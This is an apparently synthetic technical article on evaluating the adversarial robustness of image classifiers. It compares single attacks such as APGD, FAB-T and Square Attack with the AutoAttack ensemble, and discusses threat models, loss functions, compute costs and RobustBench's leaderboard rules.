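# Single strong attacks versus AutoAttack for judging adversarial robustness

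## Robust accuracy and what it means for one attack to stand in for several

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "cat" or "truck". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Small, deliberate changes to the pixel values can often turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even when a person would see no difference between the two pictures. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and an attack is a procedure that searches for one. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier withstands attacks.

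Researchers commonly measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed it as a minimal test for any new defence, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of robust classifiers based on it. The test is slow, and an appendix to *RobustBench* reports that one run on a mid-sized network took 11.8 hours on a single graphics card. If one well-chosen attack gave the same result, much of that time would be wasted. Whether it does depends on how "the same result" and "one attack" are defined.

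### Threat models

Measuring robustness requires a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make to a picture. Without that limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck. For a correctly classified picture x, Croce and Hein define the threat model as the set of pictures z whose distance from x is at most ε (epsilon). A picture in that set is adversarial if its pixel values are valid and the classifier assigns it the wrong class. The attacker usually knows everything about the network, including its weights.

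The distance is usually a norm of the change δ = z − x. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the l2 norm is Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. RobustBench scales pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and sets a limit ε for each norm and dataset. CIFAR-10 has tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 for testing. Its l-infinity limit is 8/255, so each of the 3,072 values in a picture may move by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, and its l2 limit is 0.5. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its l-infinity limit is 4/255. These limits come from earlier literature and are meant to keep the true class of the picture the same.

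On CIFAR-10, the l∞ limit of 8/255 and the l2 limit of 0.5 each allow changes that the other forbids. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, while the l2 limit lets a single value move by half its full range. Robust accuracy under one norm therefore can't stand in for robust accuracy under another. The l1 norm favours changes to a few pixels, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) complain in *Adversarial Frontiers* that existing benchmarks leave out such sparse changes.

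### PGD and adversarial training

Most attacks on this kind of problem descend from projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method. For the l-infinity norm one step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Here x is the original picture, x_t the altered picture after t steps, y the correct class and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the network does worse on the correct class. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The attack uses only the sign of each rate, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α, the step size. The projection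 Π moves any value more than ε from its original back to the edge of the permitted set S. With ε at 8 brightness levels and α at 2, a value that keeps moving the same way reaches the edge in four steps, and the projection undoes the fifth. For l2, the step uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of its sign, and the projection shortens the whole change vector.

The search usually starts at a random point near x. It can fail if the step size is too large or too small, if the loss flattens out, or if the search ends at a local maximum with a higher one nearby.

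Adversarial training turns the same search into a defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst permitted change to each training picture. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to do well on those worst cases. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum (with seven steps on CIFAR-10 in the original work), and training updates the weights using the pictures PGD returns. The strongest entries on RobustBench in 2021 were still variants of this method.

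### Why every measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. An input that the classifier gets wrong with no attack at all also counts as a failure. Computing this share exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method avoids a running time that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Researchers therefore use attacks instead. Finding an adversarial example proves that the classifier is not robust on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed an example that exists.

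The share of inputs that an attack fails to break is either equal to the true robust accuracy or larger, and how much larger depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but its accuracy was 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. All three accuracies under attack are upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, and the lowest is the most informative.

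An ensemble runs several attacks on the same inputs and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Write c_a(x) = 1 if input x survives attack a, and 0 if it does not. The ensemble's figure is the average over inputs of the smallest c_a(x), and that smallest value can never exceed the value for any particular member. An ensemble therefore never gives a higher robust accuracy than the best of its members, and it gives a lower one whenever the members break different inputs. Take ten inputs, all of them correct before the attack:

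| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |
| A and B together | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 20% |

A cross marks a broken input. Each attack breaks five of the ten inputs, and only inputs 9 and 10 resist both, so robust accuracy against the pair is 20%. Someone who ran both attacks and reported the lower accuracy would report 50%, which is 30 points too high. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, describes an extreme case with n inputs and n attacks, each breaking a different single input. Each attack alone leaves n − 1 inputs unbroken, but together they leave none. Averaging over attacks is worse still, because adding a useless attack raises the average. In the table, a third attack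 that broke nothing would raise it from 50% to 67%. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis*, criticized a benchmark for averaging this way, because security calls for worst-case analysis.

Milder versions of the ten-input example occur in practice. On a CIFAR-10 network trained by Wang and Zhang, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 29.73% with APGD-T, a gradient attack in AutoAttack, and 29.10% with FAB-T, another AutoAttack member, which looks for the nearest class boundary. The full ensemble lowered it to 26.93%. FAB-T failed on more than 200 of the 10,000 test images for which another attack in the ensemble succeeded.

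Early signs suggest that an ensemble often gains little over its strongest single attack on a typical network. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend taking the worst result for each input but concede that the strongest single attack usually comes very close to it. Goodfellow tried this on a network for handwritten digits. He combined a 40-step PGD attack, a 1,000-step PGD attack and random noise, and the combination was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. This was only one network, and a large gain would have been surprising because the two main attacks were versions of the same method.

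### Three kinds of agreement with AutoAttack

The gap to AutoAttack is robust accuracy under the single attack minus robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percentage points. A positive gap means the single attack overstates robustness. The gap can be negative for an attack from outside the AutoAttack ensemble, but not for a member of the ensemble in the same run.

*Agreement on the figure* means that the gap stays within a stated tolerance. A sensible tolerance is no smaller than the variation caused by AutoAttack's own randomness. When RobustBench repeated the evaluation with four random seeds on each of four networks, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.018 points. Half a point, or 50 images on CIFAR-10, is a more practical tolerance. RobustBench accepted an average difference below 0.5 points when it replaced AutoAttack with a shortened targeted attack for a side analysis of l2-robust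 networks.

*Agreement on the ranking* means that the two evaluations put a set of defences in the same order. This is what a leaderboard needs.

*Agreement on the verdict* means that the single attack and AutoAttack lead to the same judgement on whether a defence holds or collapses. That judgement requires a threshold for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 a natural threshold is 10%, because a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on a tenth of the test images whatever the attacker does. A defence that scores lower does worse than that classifier and has no value by this measure.

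The invented cases below, each with two defences P and Q, show that one of these kinds of agreement can hold while another fails. The tolerance is half a percentage point, and the threshold for collapse is 10%.

| AutoAttack (P, Q) | Single attack (P, Q) | Figure | Ranking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3, 50.1 | 50.4, 50.5 | agrees | differs | agrees |
| 52.0, 45.0 | 58.0, 51.0 | differs | agrees | agrees |
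| 52.0, 3.0 | 58.0, 35.0 | differs | agrees | differs |
| 4.0, 1.0 | 7.0, 8.0 | differs | differs | agrees |
| 52.0, 9.8 | 52.1, 10.2 | agrees | agrees | differs |

The last row matters little, because when the figures agree, the verdict can differ only for a defence right at the line. The first row matters more. If every gap lies between zero and some tolerance t, two defences can swap places only when their AutoAttack figures differ by less than t. In the 2020 paper's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the entries from seventh to fourteenth place run from 60.97% down to 59.53%, about 0.2 points apart on average. An attack with gaps of up to half a point could reorder many of those entries, but it could not move any of them past a defence at 55%.

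Rankings have another weakness, whichever attack is used: each is measured at a single value of ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε beyond the RobustBench setting, using AutoAttack throughout, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under l2. An attack that reproduces the official ranking has therefore reproduced it at only one value of ε.

Croce and Hein's results include real examples of most of the cases in the table. Their gradient attack with cross-entropy loss, APGD-CE, gives a robust accuracy of 71.40% for a defence by Zhang and Xu and 61.74% for one by Carmon and colleagues. Full AutoAttack reverses the order, with 36.45% for Zhang and Xu's defence and 59.53% for Carmon and colleagues'. For a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, APGD-CE gives 8.16% and AutoAttack 0.28%, so APGD-CE's figure is nearly eight points too high but the verdict is still right. For a defence by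 Pang and colleagues, APGD-CE gives 89.48% and AutoAttack gives zero. Failures that large usually occur with obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random, vanishing or misleading and so give a gradient attack no useful direction to follow.

Robust accuracy itself also biases the verdict. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) points out that a defence that works partially around every input scores 0%, just like an undefended network, while one that protects only some inputs, but protects them completely, gets credit for those. "Collapse" here means only that nearly every input has some permitted change that fools the model, and such changes may be rare or hard to find by chance.

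### What counts as a single attack

A workable definition of a single attack is one search procedure with one loss function, even if it runs from several starting points or towards several target classes. Both parts of this definition need justification.

Running PGD from several random starting points does not make it an ensemble, though Goodfellow would object. He counts n random starts as a combination of n different attacks, and arithmetically he is right, since the result is again the worst case per input. Restarts can also strengthen the attack. On Mądry and colleagues' network for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, 40-step PGD gave 93.2% accuracy from one starting point and 90.4% from twenty. But restarts share PGD's weaknesses. If the gradient vanishes around an input, it is likely to vanish for the twentieth start as it did for the first, whereas an attack that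 uses no gradients may succeed. An ensemble is useful when its members fail for different reasons, and a new starting point only protects against an unlucky start. Restarts also add computation, since twenty starts of 40 steps are 800 steps per input, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Targeted runs are a similar case with a complication in the loss. APGD-T runs nine times per input, each time towards a different wrong class t, and climbs

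$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

where the z are logits, the network's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities, and π₁, π₃ and π₄ are the classes with the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. A strict reader could call this nine loss functions. It makes more sense to treat it as one formula with a slot for the target, because the procedure, the scaling and the weaknesses stay the same whichever class fills the slot. On CIFAR-10 the nine targets are all the wrong classes there are. On ImageNet they are nine out of 999, chosen because the network scored them highest on the original picture. APGD-T therefore counts as a single attack, though hardly as a cheap one: at 100 steps per target it takes 900 steps per input, nine times as many as one run of APGD-CE.

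The hardest case is a method that changes its loss midway. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Probability Margin Attack. Its main loss is p_max − p_y, the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. At first, the attack optimizes only one of these terms, either raising p_max or lowering p_y and alternating between the two from one restart to the next. It then switches to the full difference. In the paper's main comparison, the attack used one start and 100 steps, switching after 25, so taken literally it used more than one loss function.

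Xie and colleagues still call the Probability Margin Attack an individual attack, and on balance that seems right. It follows one trajectory, in which the first stage supplies the starting point for the rest, and the first stage's loss is part of the final loss. A program would be an ensemble of two attacks if it ran PGD on cross-entropy to the end, started afresh with PGD on a margin loss, and counted an input as broken if either run succeeded. Each run would be a complete attack, and either could be dropped without affecting the other. With several restarts, the Probability Margin Attack is closer to an ensemble, since odd and even restarts begin with different losses. But all restarts finish on the same loss, so it still counts as a single attack, if only just. Xie and colleagues seem to draw the line in about the same place, because they use the word "ensemble" for separate combinations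 of their attack with other methods.

### Agreeing with AutoAttack and being right

AutoAttack's figure is itself only an upper bound. A single attack can match it perfectly and share its error.

For a few networks, certificates can show how large that error could be. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a given input alters the network's answer, and the share of test inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For a handwritten-digit network by Zhang and colleagues, Croce and Hein report a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an AutoAttack result of 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so AutoAttack's figure is at most 0.64 points too high, and an attack that gives a similar figure on this network is also close to the true value.

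The opposite happened with a defence by Xiao and colleagues. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 18.50%. The RobustBench team then ran Square Attack, the one member of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, from 30 random starts instead of one and got 7.40%. This counts as a single attack under the definition above, and its gap to AutoAttack is −11.1 points. An attack that gave exactly 18.50% would have had a gap of zero while overstating robustness by at least 11 points. AutoAttack's 18.50% and Square Attack's 7.40% also fall on opposite sides of the 10% line, so they lead to different verdicts. Since both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, the lower one is always the better estimate, and a negative gap means that AutoAttack overstated robustness.

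Most negative gaps are much smaller. In Croce and Hein's main evaluation, AutoAttack failed to lower the published robust accuracy for only one of 49 networks. The published figure for that network was 52.81%, against AutoAttack's 52.84%, a difference of three pictures in 10,000. It came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which took far more computation. But a small difference between attacks is weak evidence that both are near the true robust accuracy. Certified bounds are often far below the attack figures, particularly for networks not trained for certification, and in those cases the distance between AutoAttack's figure and the true one is unknown. One of Scionis and colleagues' main complaints is that a high figure may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and AutoAttack alone can't show which.

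## The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein created AutoAttack in an attempt to eliminate weak evaluations. Stronger attacks had broken many defences after publication, and they found that even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines could evaluate a defence badly. They attributed much of the problem to how researchers used PGD. Its fixed step size has to be tuned for each network, so they replaced it with a schedule that adjusts itself. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, can leave the search with no direction to move in, so they designed another loss. Most papers also ran only PGD or a weaker variant, so Croce and Hein added two existing attacks that work differently, FAB and Square Attack, to cover networks on which gradient ascent fails. Each of the four attacks keeps the same settings for every network, dataset and norm.

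### APGD

APGD (Auto-PGD) leaves the user one choice, the number of steps, and AutoAttack sets it to 100. Each step computes

$$z^{(k+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} g^{(k)}\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

Here x is the altered picture and η is the step size. The projection P and the direction g, which comes from the loss gradient, are the same as in PGD. An ordinary PGD step would land at z. With α set to 0.75, APGD moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous move. This momentum matters most early, when the steps are large.

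The initial step size is 2ε, the full width of the permitted range (16 brightness levels when ε is 8). The first step therefore moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to an edge of its range, wherever it started.

At a series of checkpoints, APGD either keeps the step size or halves it. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is shorter than the previous one by 3% of the total steps, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore spends a long time exploring with big steps before it refines. Halving the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints would reduce it from 16 brightness levels to an eighth of a level.

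Either of two conditions triggers a halving:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the opening stretch of 22 steps, that means 16 or fewer.
2. The best loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step size there.

The second condition catches searches that cycle without making progress. A search that repeatedly makes three small gains and then loses them all in one bad step would always pass the 75% test.

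After halving the step size, the search also returns to the best point found so far. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to start where the loss is highest. The schedule scales with the number of steps, so in a run of 1,000 the first checkpoint comes at step 220. Croce and Hein observed that the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher. With fixed-step PGD, the loss tended to level off early, whatever the step size.

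They also compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, giving every version the same number of steps and restarts. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average improvement was modest. The strongest single version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD left 54.00%. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to the new loss lowered the average much further, to 48.53%. The average includes several networks on which cross-entropy fails badly, so a typical network would show a smaller difference. Still, the loss seems to have mattered more than the schedule. APGD also avoids the search for the best step size, which varied from network to network.

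APGD lost mostly on networks where PGD did best with a constant step size of 2ε. Steps that large hardly follow the gradient, and Croce and Hein compare the result to an informed random search. They suspect that these defences distort the loss too much for ordinary gradient ascent to work.

### Cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio

For a picture of class y with logits z₁ to z_K, cross-entropy and its gradient are

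$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

where p_i is the probability the network gives to class i. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term of the gradient carries a factor close to zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and below a certain size the factor becomes exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so an l-infinity attack stays where it is.

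A network can reach this state without being any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by a large constant pushes p_y towards 1, but the highest logit stays highest, so the network's answers don't change.

The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) removes this weakness by dividing one difference of logits by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

This is the untargeted form. The targeted form, used by APGD-T, replaces the highest wrong logit with the target's logit and, in the denominator, replaces the third-highest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-highest.

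Suppose a network with four classes gives the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Then DLR is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The targeted loss for the third class is (1 − 5)/(5 − 0.5), or about −0.89. The table shows how the losses change when 10 is added to every logit, and when every logit is multiplied by 100.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR (third class) |
|---|---|---|---|
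| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.149 | −0.5 | −0.89 |
| 15, 13, 11, 10 | 0.149 | −0.5 | −0.89 |
| 500, 300, 100, 0 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 | −0.5 | −0.89 |

Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change DLR because the 10 cancels in each difference. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change it either, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Cross-entropy is also unaffected by the shift, but the rescaling changes it. The second class's probability becomes e⁻²⁰⁰, roughly 2⁻²⁸⁹, which is too small for the usual single-precision format, where exponents only go down to about −127.

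The untargeted DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the input correctly, and turns positive once the network is wrong. For example, if an attack moved the logits to 3, 4, 1 and 0, DLR would be +1/3. The targeted version needs its more complicated denominator because the simpler one can make the loss constant. If the target ranked third and the correct class first, the simpler denominator would give (1 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −1. The loss would stay at −1 as long as the order of the classes didn't change, so the gradient would be zero.

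The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner is an older alternative that uses only the numerator of DLR. It also turns positive when the network is wrong, but it grows with the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle still interfere with the attack. On individual networks in Croce and Hein's comparison, the margin loss gave a robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR, and never more than 5 points lower. On networks trained for l2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

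The network by Pang and colleagues, whose robust accuracy was 89.48% under APGD-CE and zero under AutoAttack, shows how much the scale of the logits can matter. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) ran PGD with cross-entropy on it and measured a robust accuracy of 90.2% with either of two step sizes. After they divided the logits by a million, which doesn't change the network's predictions, the same attack lowered robust accuracy to 12.9% with the smaller step size and 2.5% with the larger.

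AutoAttack still includes a cross-entropy attack, partly because the loss is so widely used and partly because the attack did best on randomized defences, whose output for the same picture can vary from one run to the next. With these defences, a picture pushed just across the decision boundary may be classified correctly on another run. Raising the cross-entropy lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, which makes the misclassification more likely to persist.

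### FAB-T

APGD searches for a high loss inside the permitted set. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it, and the input counts as broken if that change is no larger than ε. One run of FAB can therefore give the robust accuracy for every ε.

The targeted version, FAB-T, works with the boundary between the correct class c and a target class t, where the two logits are equal. Writing f_c and f_t for these logits, it replaces the boundary near the current picture x⁽ⁱ⁾ with a flat approximation:

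$$f_t(x^{(i)}) - f_c(x^{(i)}) + \big\langle \nabla f_t(x^{(i)}) - \nabla f_c(x^{(i)}),\; z - x^{(i)} \big\rangle = 0$$

The distance from the current picture to this plane is

$$d_p = \frac{|f_t(x^{(i)}) - f_c(x^{(i)})|}{\|\nabla f_t(x^{(i)}) - \nabla f_c(x^{(i)})\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

For the l-infinity norm, q is 1, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference. If the target's logit is 2 below the correct one and the sum is 100, the plane is 0.02 away, or about 5 brightness levels, which is within the usual limit of 8.

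Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The attack finds the nearest valid picture on the plane twice, once starting from the current picture and once from the original.
2. It mixes the two results. The weight on the one from the original is the current picture's distance to the plane divided by the sum of both distances, with a cap of 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. This pulls the search back towards the original.
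3. It overshoots the plane by 5%, because the real boundary is curved and may lie slightly further on.
4. If the network now gives a wrong answer, the attack records the picture if it is the closest so far, then moves 10% of the way back towards the original and carries on from there.

This way, the search follows the boundary while moving closer to the original picture. At the end, the attack uses three more forward passes to look for the exact point where the line between the original and the best picture found crosses the boundary.

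FAB-T has no step size to tune, because the distance to the plane sets the length of each step. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect it either, because a factor of 100 would cancel between the numerator and denominator of the distance. On Pang and colleagues' network, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without tuning or rescaling. AutoAttack includes FAB-T largely for such cases, where a poor scale or step size hides a useful gradient.

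The original FAB compares the planes of all wrong classes at every iteration and moves toward the nearest. This requires the gradient of every logit, which means a thousand gradients on ImageNet. FAB-T needs only the gradient of f_t − f_c and runs once for each of the same nine target classes as APGD-T. It succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, even if that class is not the target.

FAB-T still needs informative gradients. Xiao and colleagues' defence makes the network's output discontinuous, and AutoAttack overstated its robustness by at least 11 points. FAB-T found no adversarial examples for the images that the network classified correctly, so accuracy stayed at 79.28%. FAB is also poorly suited to randomized defences, because it stops on or just beyond the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct answer.

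### Square Attack

Square Attack is a black-box method that uses only the scores the network returns. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it on random search. The attack repeatedly tries a random change to the input and keeps it only if it lowers the difference between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score. It succeeds when this difference falls below zero.

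For the l-infinity norm, the attack begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel of each stripe up or down by ε at random. Each iteration then picks a square at a random position and sets the change in each colour channel to +ε or −ε across the whole square. Every pixel value therefore changes by ε, the most allowed, unless that would take it outside the valid range of brightness. Successful l-infinity attacks usually end up with changes of this size. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks, which process a picture in small square patches, are especially sensitive to them.

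The squares shrink over time, much as a gradient attack shortens its steps. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, and this share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the squares' sides shrink from 29 pixels to 4. The schedule was meant for 10,000 iterations, but AutoAttack stops at 5,000, so it never uses the smallest squares.

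Under l2, the attack can't change one part of the image freely, because the limit applies to all changes combined. It picks two windows at random and removes the change from one so that it can change the other more.

Random search has a weak guarantee. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a smooth objective and suitable random steps, it approaches a point where the gradient is zero, with a bound that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of iterations. The l-infinity squares do not directly satisfy one of the assumptions, and a point with zero gradient need not be an adversarial example. The case for Square Attack is mainly empirical. It can attack networks whose gradients are zero or misleading, and it lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' defence to 20.44%, against 32.34% for APGD-T.

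### Order, versions and cost

AutoAttack runs APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack in that order, and each attack runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. The order saves time but hardly affects the final accuracy, since an input counts as broken whichever attack breaks it. The accuracy after the first stage is APGD-CE's own result, but each later figure is the combined result of all the attacks run so far. If FAB-T lowers the accuracy by 0.1 points, it has broken 0.1% of all the test inputs, all of them ones that APGD-CE and APGD-T failed to break. On its own, it might have broken nearly all the same inputs as APGD-T. To compare single attacks with AutoAttack, a researcher has to run each one on the full test set, and the software has a separate mode for this.

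*AutoAttack*, the public code for the ensemble (Croce and Hein, 2020), has three main versions. The "standard" version consists of the four attacks in the form described here, with one run of APGD-CE and nine target classes each for APGD-T and FAB-T. Before August 2020 it used untargeted DLR and FAB attacks. Switching to targeted attacks made the test faster, made it suitable for datasets with many classes, and strengthened the DLR attack. Nine targets gave a lower robust accuracy than five untargeted restarts for 35 of 36 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and ImageNet.

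The "plus" version adds the untargeted DLR and FAB attacks to the standard four and runs all three untargeted gradient attacks from five starting points. The "rand" version, for randomized defences, runs only APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR. It averages 20 gradient computations at each step to cancel some of the randomness, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. In March 2021 Croce and Hein added support for the l1 norm, with modified forms of APGD and Square Attack.

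In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) counted the forward and backward passes that the standard version needs for an input that survives all four attacks. An APGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, and a FAB-T step takes two forward passes and one backward pass. FAB-T's final search adds three forward passes per target. Square Attack takes one forward pass per iteration.

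| Attack | Forward | Backward | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2.1% |
| APGD-T | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 18.5% |
| FAB-T | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 | 28.0% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 51.4% |
| AutoAttack | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 | 100% |

The two APGD attacks account for about a fifth of the worst-case compute, and Square Attack alone accounts for more than half. These shares hold if a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, which Melamed and colleagues consider roughly right. If it took twice as long, Square Attack's share would fall to 43% and APGD-T's would rise to 23%.

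Few test sets need the full 9,727 passes per image, because many images drop out early. The network by Carmon and colleagues correctly classifies 89.69% of CIFAR-10 images before any attack, 61.74% after APGD-CE, and at most 59.54% after both APGD attacks, so AutoAttack needs at most about 5,900 passes per image on average. About 78% of these go to FAB-T and Square Attack, which together lower the network's robust accuracy by at most 0.01 points. For Pang and colleagues' broken network, the average is at most about 1,800, because no images survive APGD-T. AutoAttack therefore takes longest on the most robust networks, where nearly all the extra time goes to attacking images that resisted APGD.

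### RobustBench and its entry rules

Croce and Hein described AutoAttack as a minimal test, not "the ultimate adversarial attack". RobustBench adopted it as its standard evaluation in October 2020 because it needs no tuning, combines white-box and black-box attacks, and had lowered the published figures for almost every defence. The RobustBench team runs the test itself on submitted networks, and each entry needs a public paper. A second column on the leaderboard gives the lowest robust accuracy achieved by any attack, and the team invites outsiders to supply such results. The team also promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack without tunable settings consistently did better on many networks with a similar amount of computation.

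Three kinds of defence can't enter:

- **Networks whose gradients are generally zero**, for example because they round pixel values to a few levels. Gradient attacks fail on them, black-box attacks tend to be weaker, and attacks designed for one defence are hard to standardize.
- **Networks with random components.** Averaging gradients often works against them but isn't always sufficient. Their answers can also change between runs, so robust accuracy needs a different definition.
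- **Networks that run an optimization loop while classifying a picture.** Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

The RobustBench team argues that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness, unless they come with certificates. It admits that the rules may bias the leaderboard and says it would relax them if a reliable standard test appeared. The rules also exclude many of the defences on which a single gradient attack is most likely to fail. Close agreement between AutoAttack and a single attack across RobustBench entries is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on an excluded defence.

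RobustBench widened the range of networks on which researchers test attacks. Before it, they commonly tested new l-infinity attacks on the networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. The best two attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 points. With margins that small, an attack can look as good as any other because its designers tuned it to that network.

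RobustBench remains the usual reference in 2026. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 paper on how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose, calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark in the field. The software changes slowly. As of September 2025, AutoAttack's public code was last updated in May 2024. RobustBench's code was last updated in March 2025, according to an August 2025 check by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

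In April 2026 RobustBench still listed AutoAttack's result for every visible entry on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard, but it did not rank the entries by that result alone. The top entry had 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.66% under MALT, the faster attack that Melamed and colleagues proposed. MeanSparse adds an operation to that network. Its 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack would have put it first, but APGD with BPDA lowered the figure to 42.25%, so RobustBench ranked it second. BPDA substitutes a smooth approximation for parts of a network that have no useful gradient.

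## How much each attack adds on adversarially trained models

On networks whose only defence is adversarial training, AutoAttack's two APGD attacks find nearly every adversarial example that the full ensemble finds. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Less is More?* by running AutoAttack in stages and counting the images that had been broken after each one. This measures what a later attack adds to the earlier ones, but not how well it would do alone, which anyone hoping to replace AutoAttack with one attack needs to know. The best evidence on that is still Croce and Hein's original evaluation, which ran each of the four attacks separately.

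### AutoAttack in stages

Melis and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and four networks. Three are adversarially trained networks from RobustBench: two convolutional networks, a WideResNet-28-10 and a smaller PreActResNet-18, and an XCiT-L12, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The fourth is a sparse ResNet-18 with Xiao and colleagues' defence, which obfuscates gradients.

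The tests on each network started with APGD-CE alone, then added APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack one by one. Repeating these four combinations with and without random starting points, and with and without Expectation over Transformation, gave 16 configurations per norm. The three adversarially trained networks were tested with both l-infinity and l2 attacks, for 32 configurations each, and the sparse ResNet with only l-infinity attacks.

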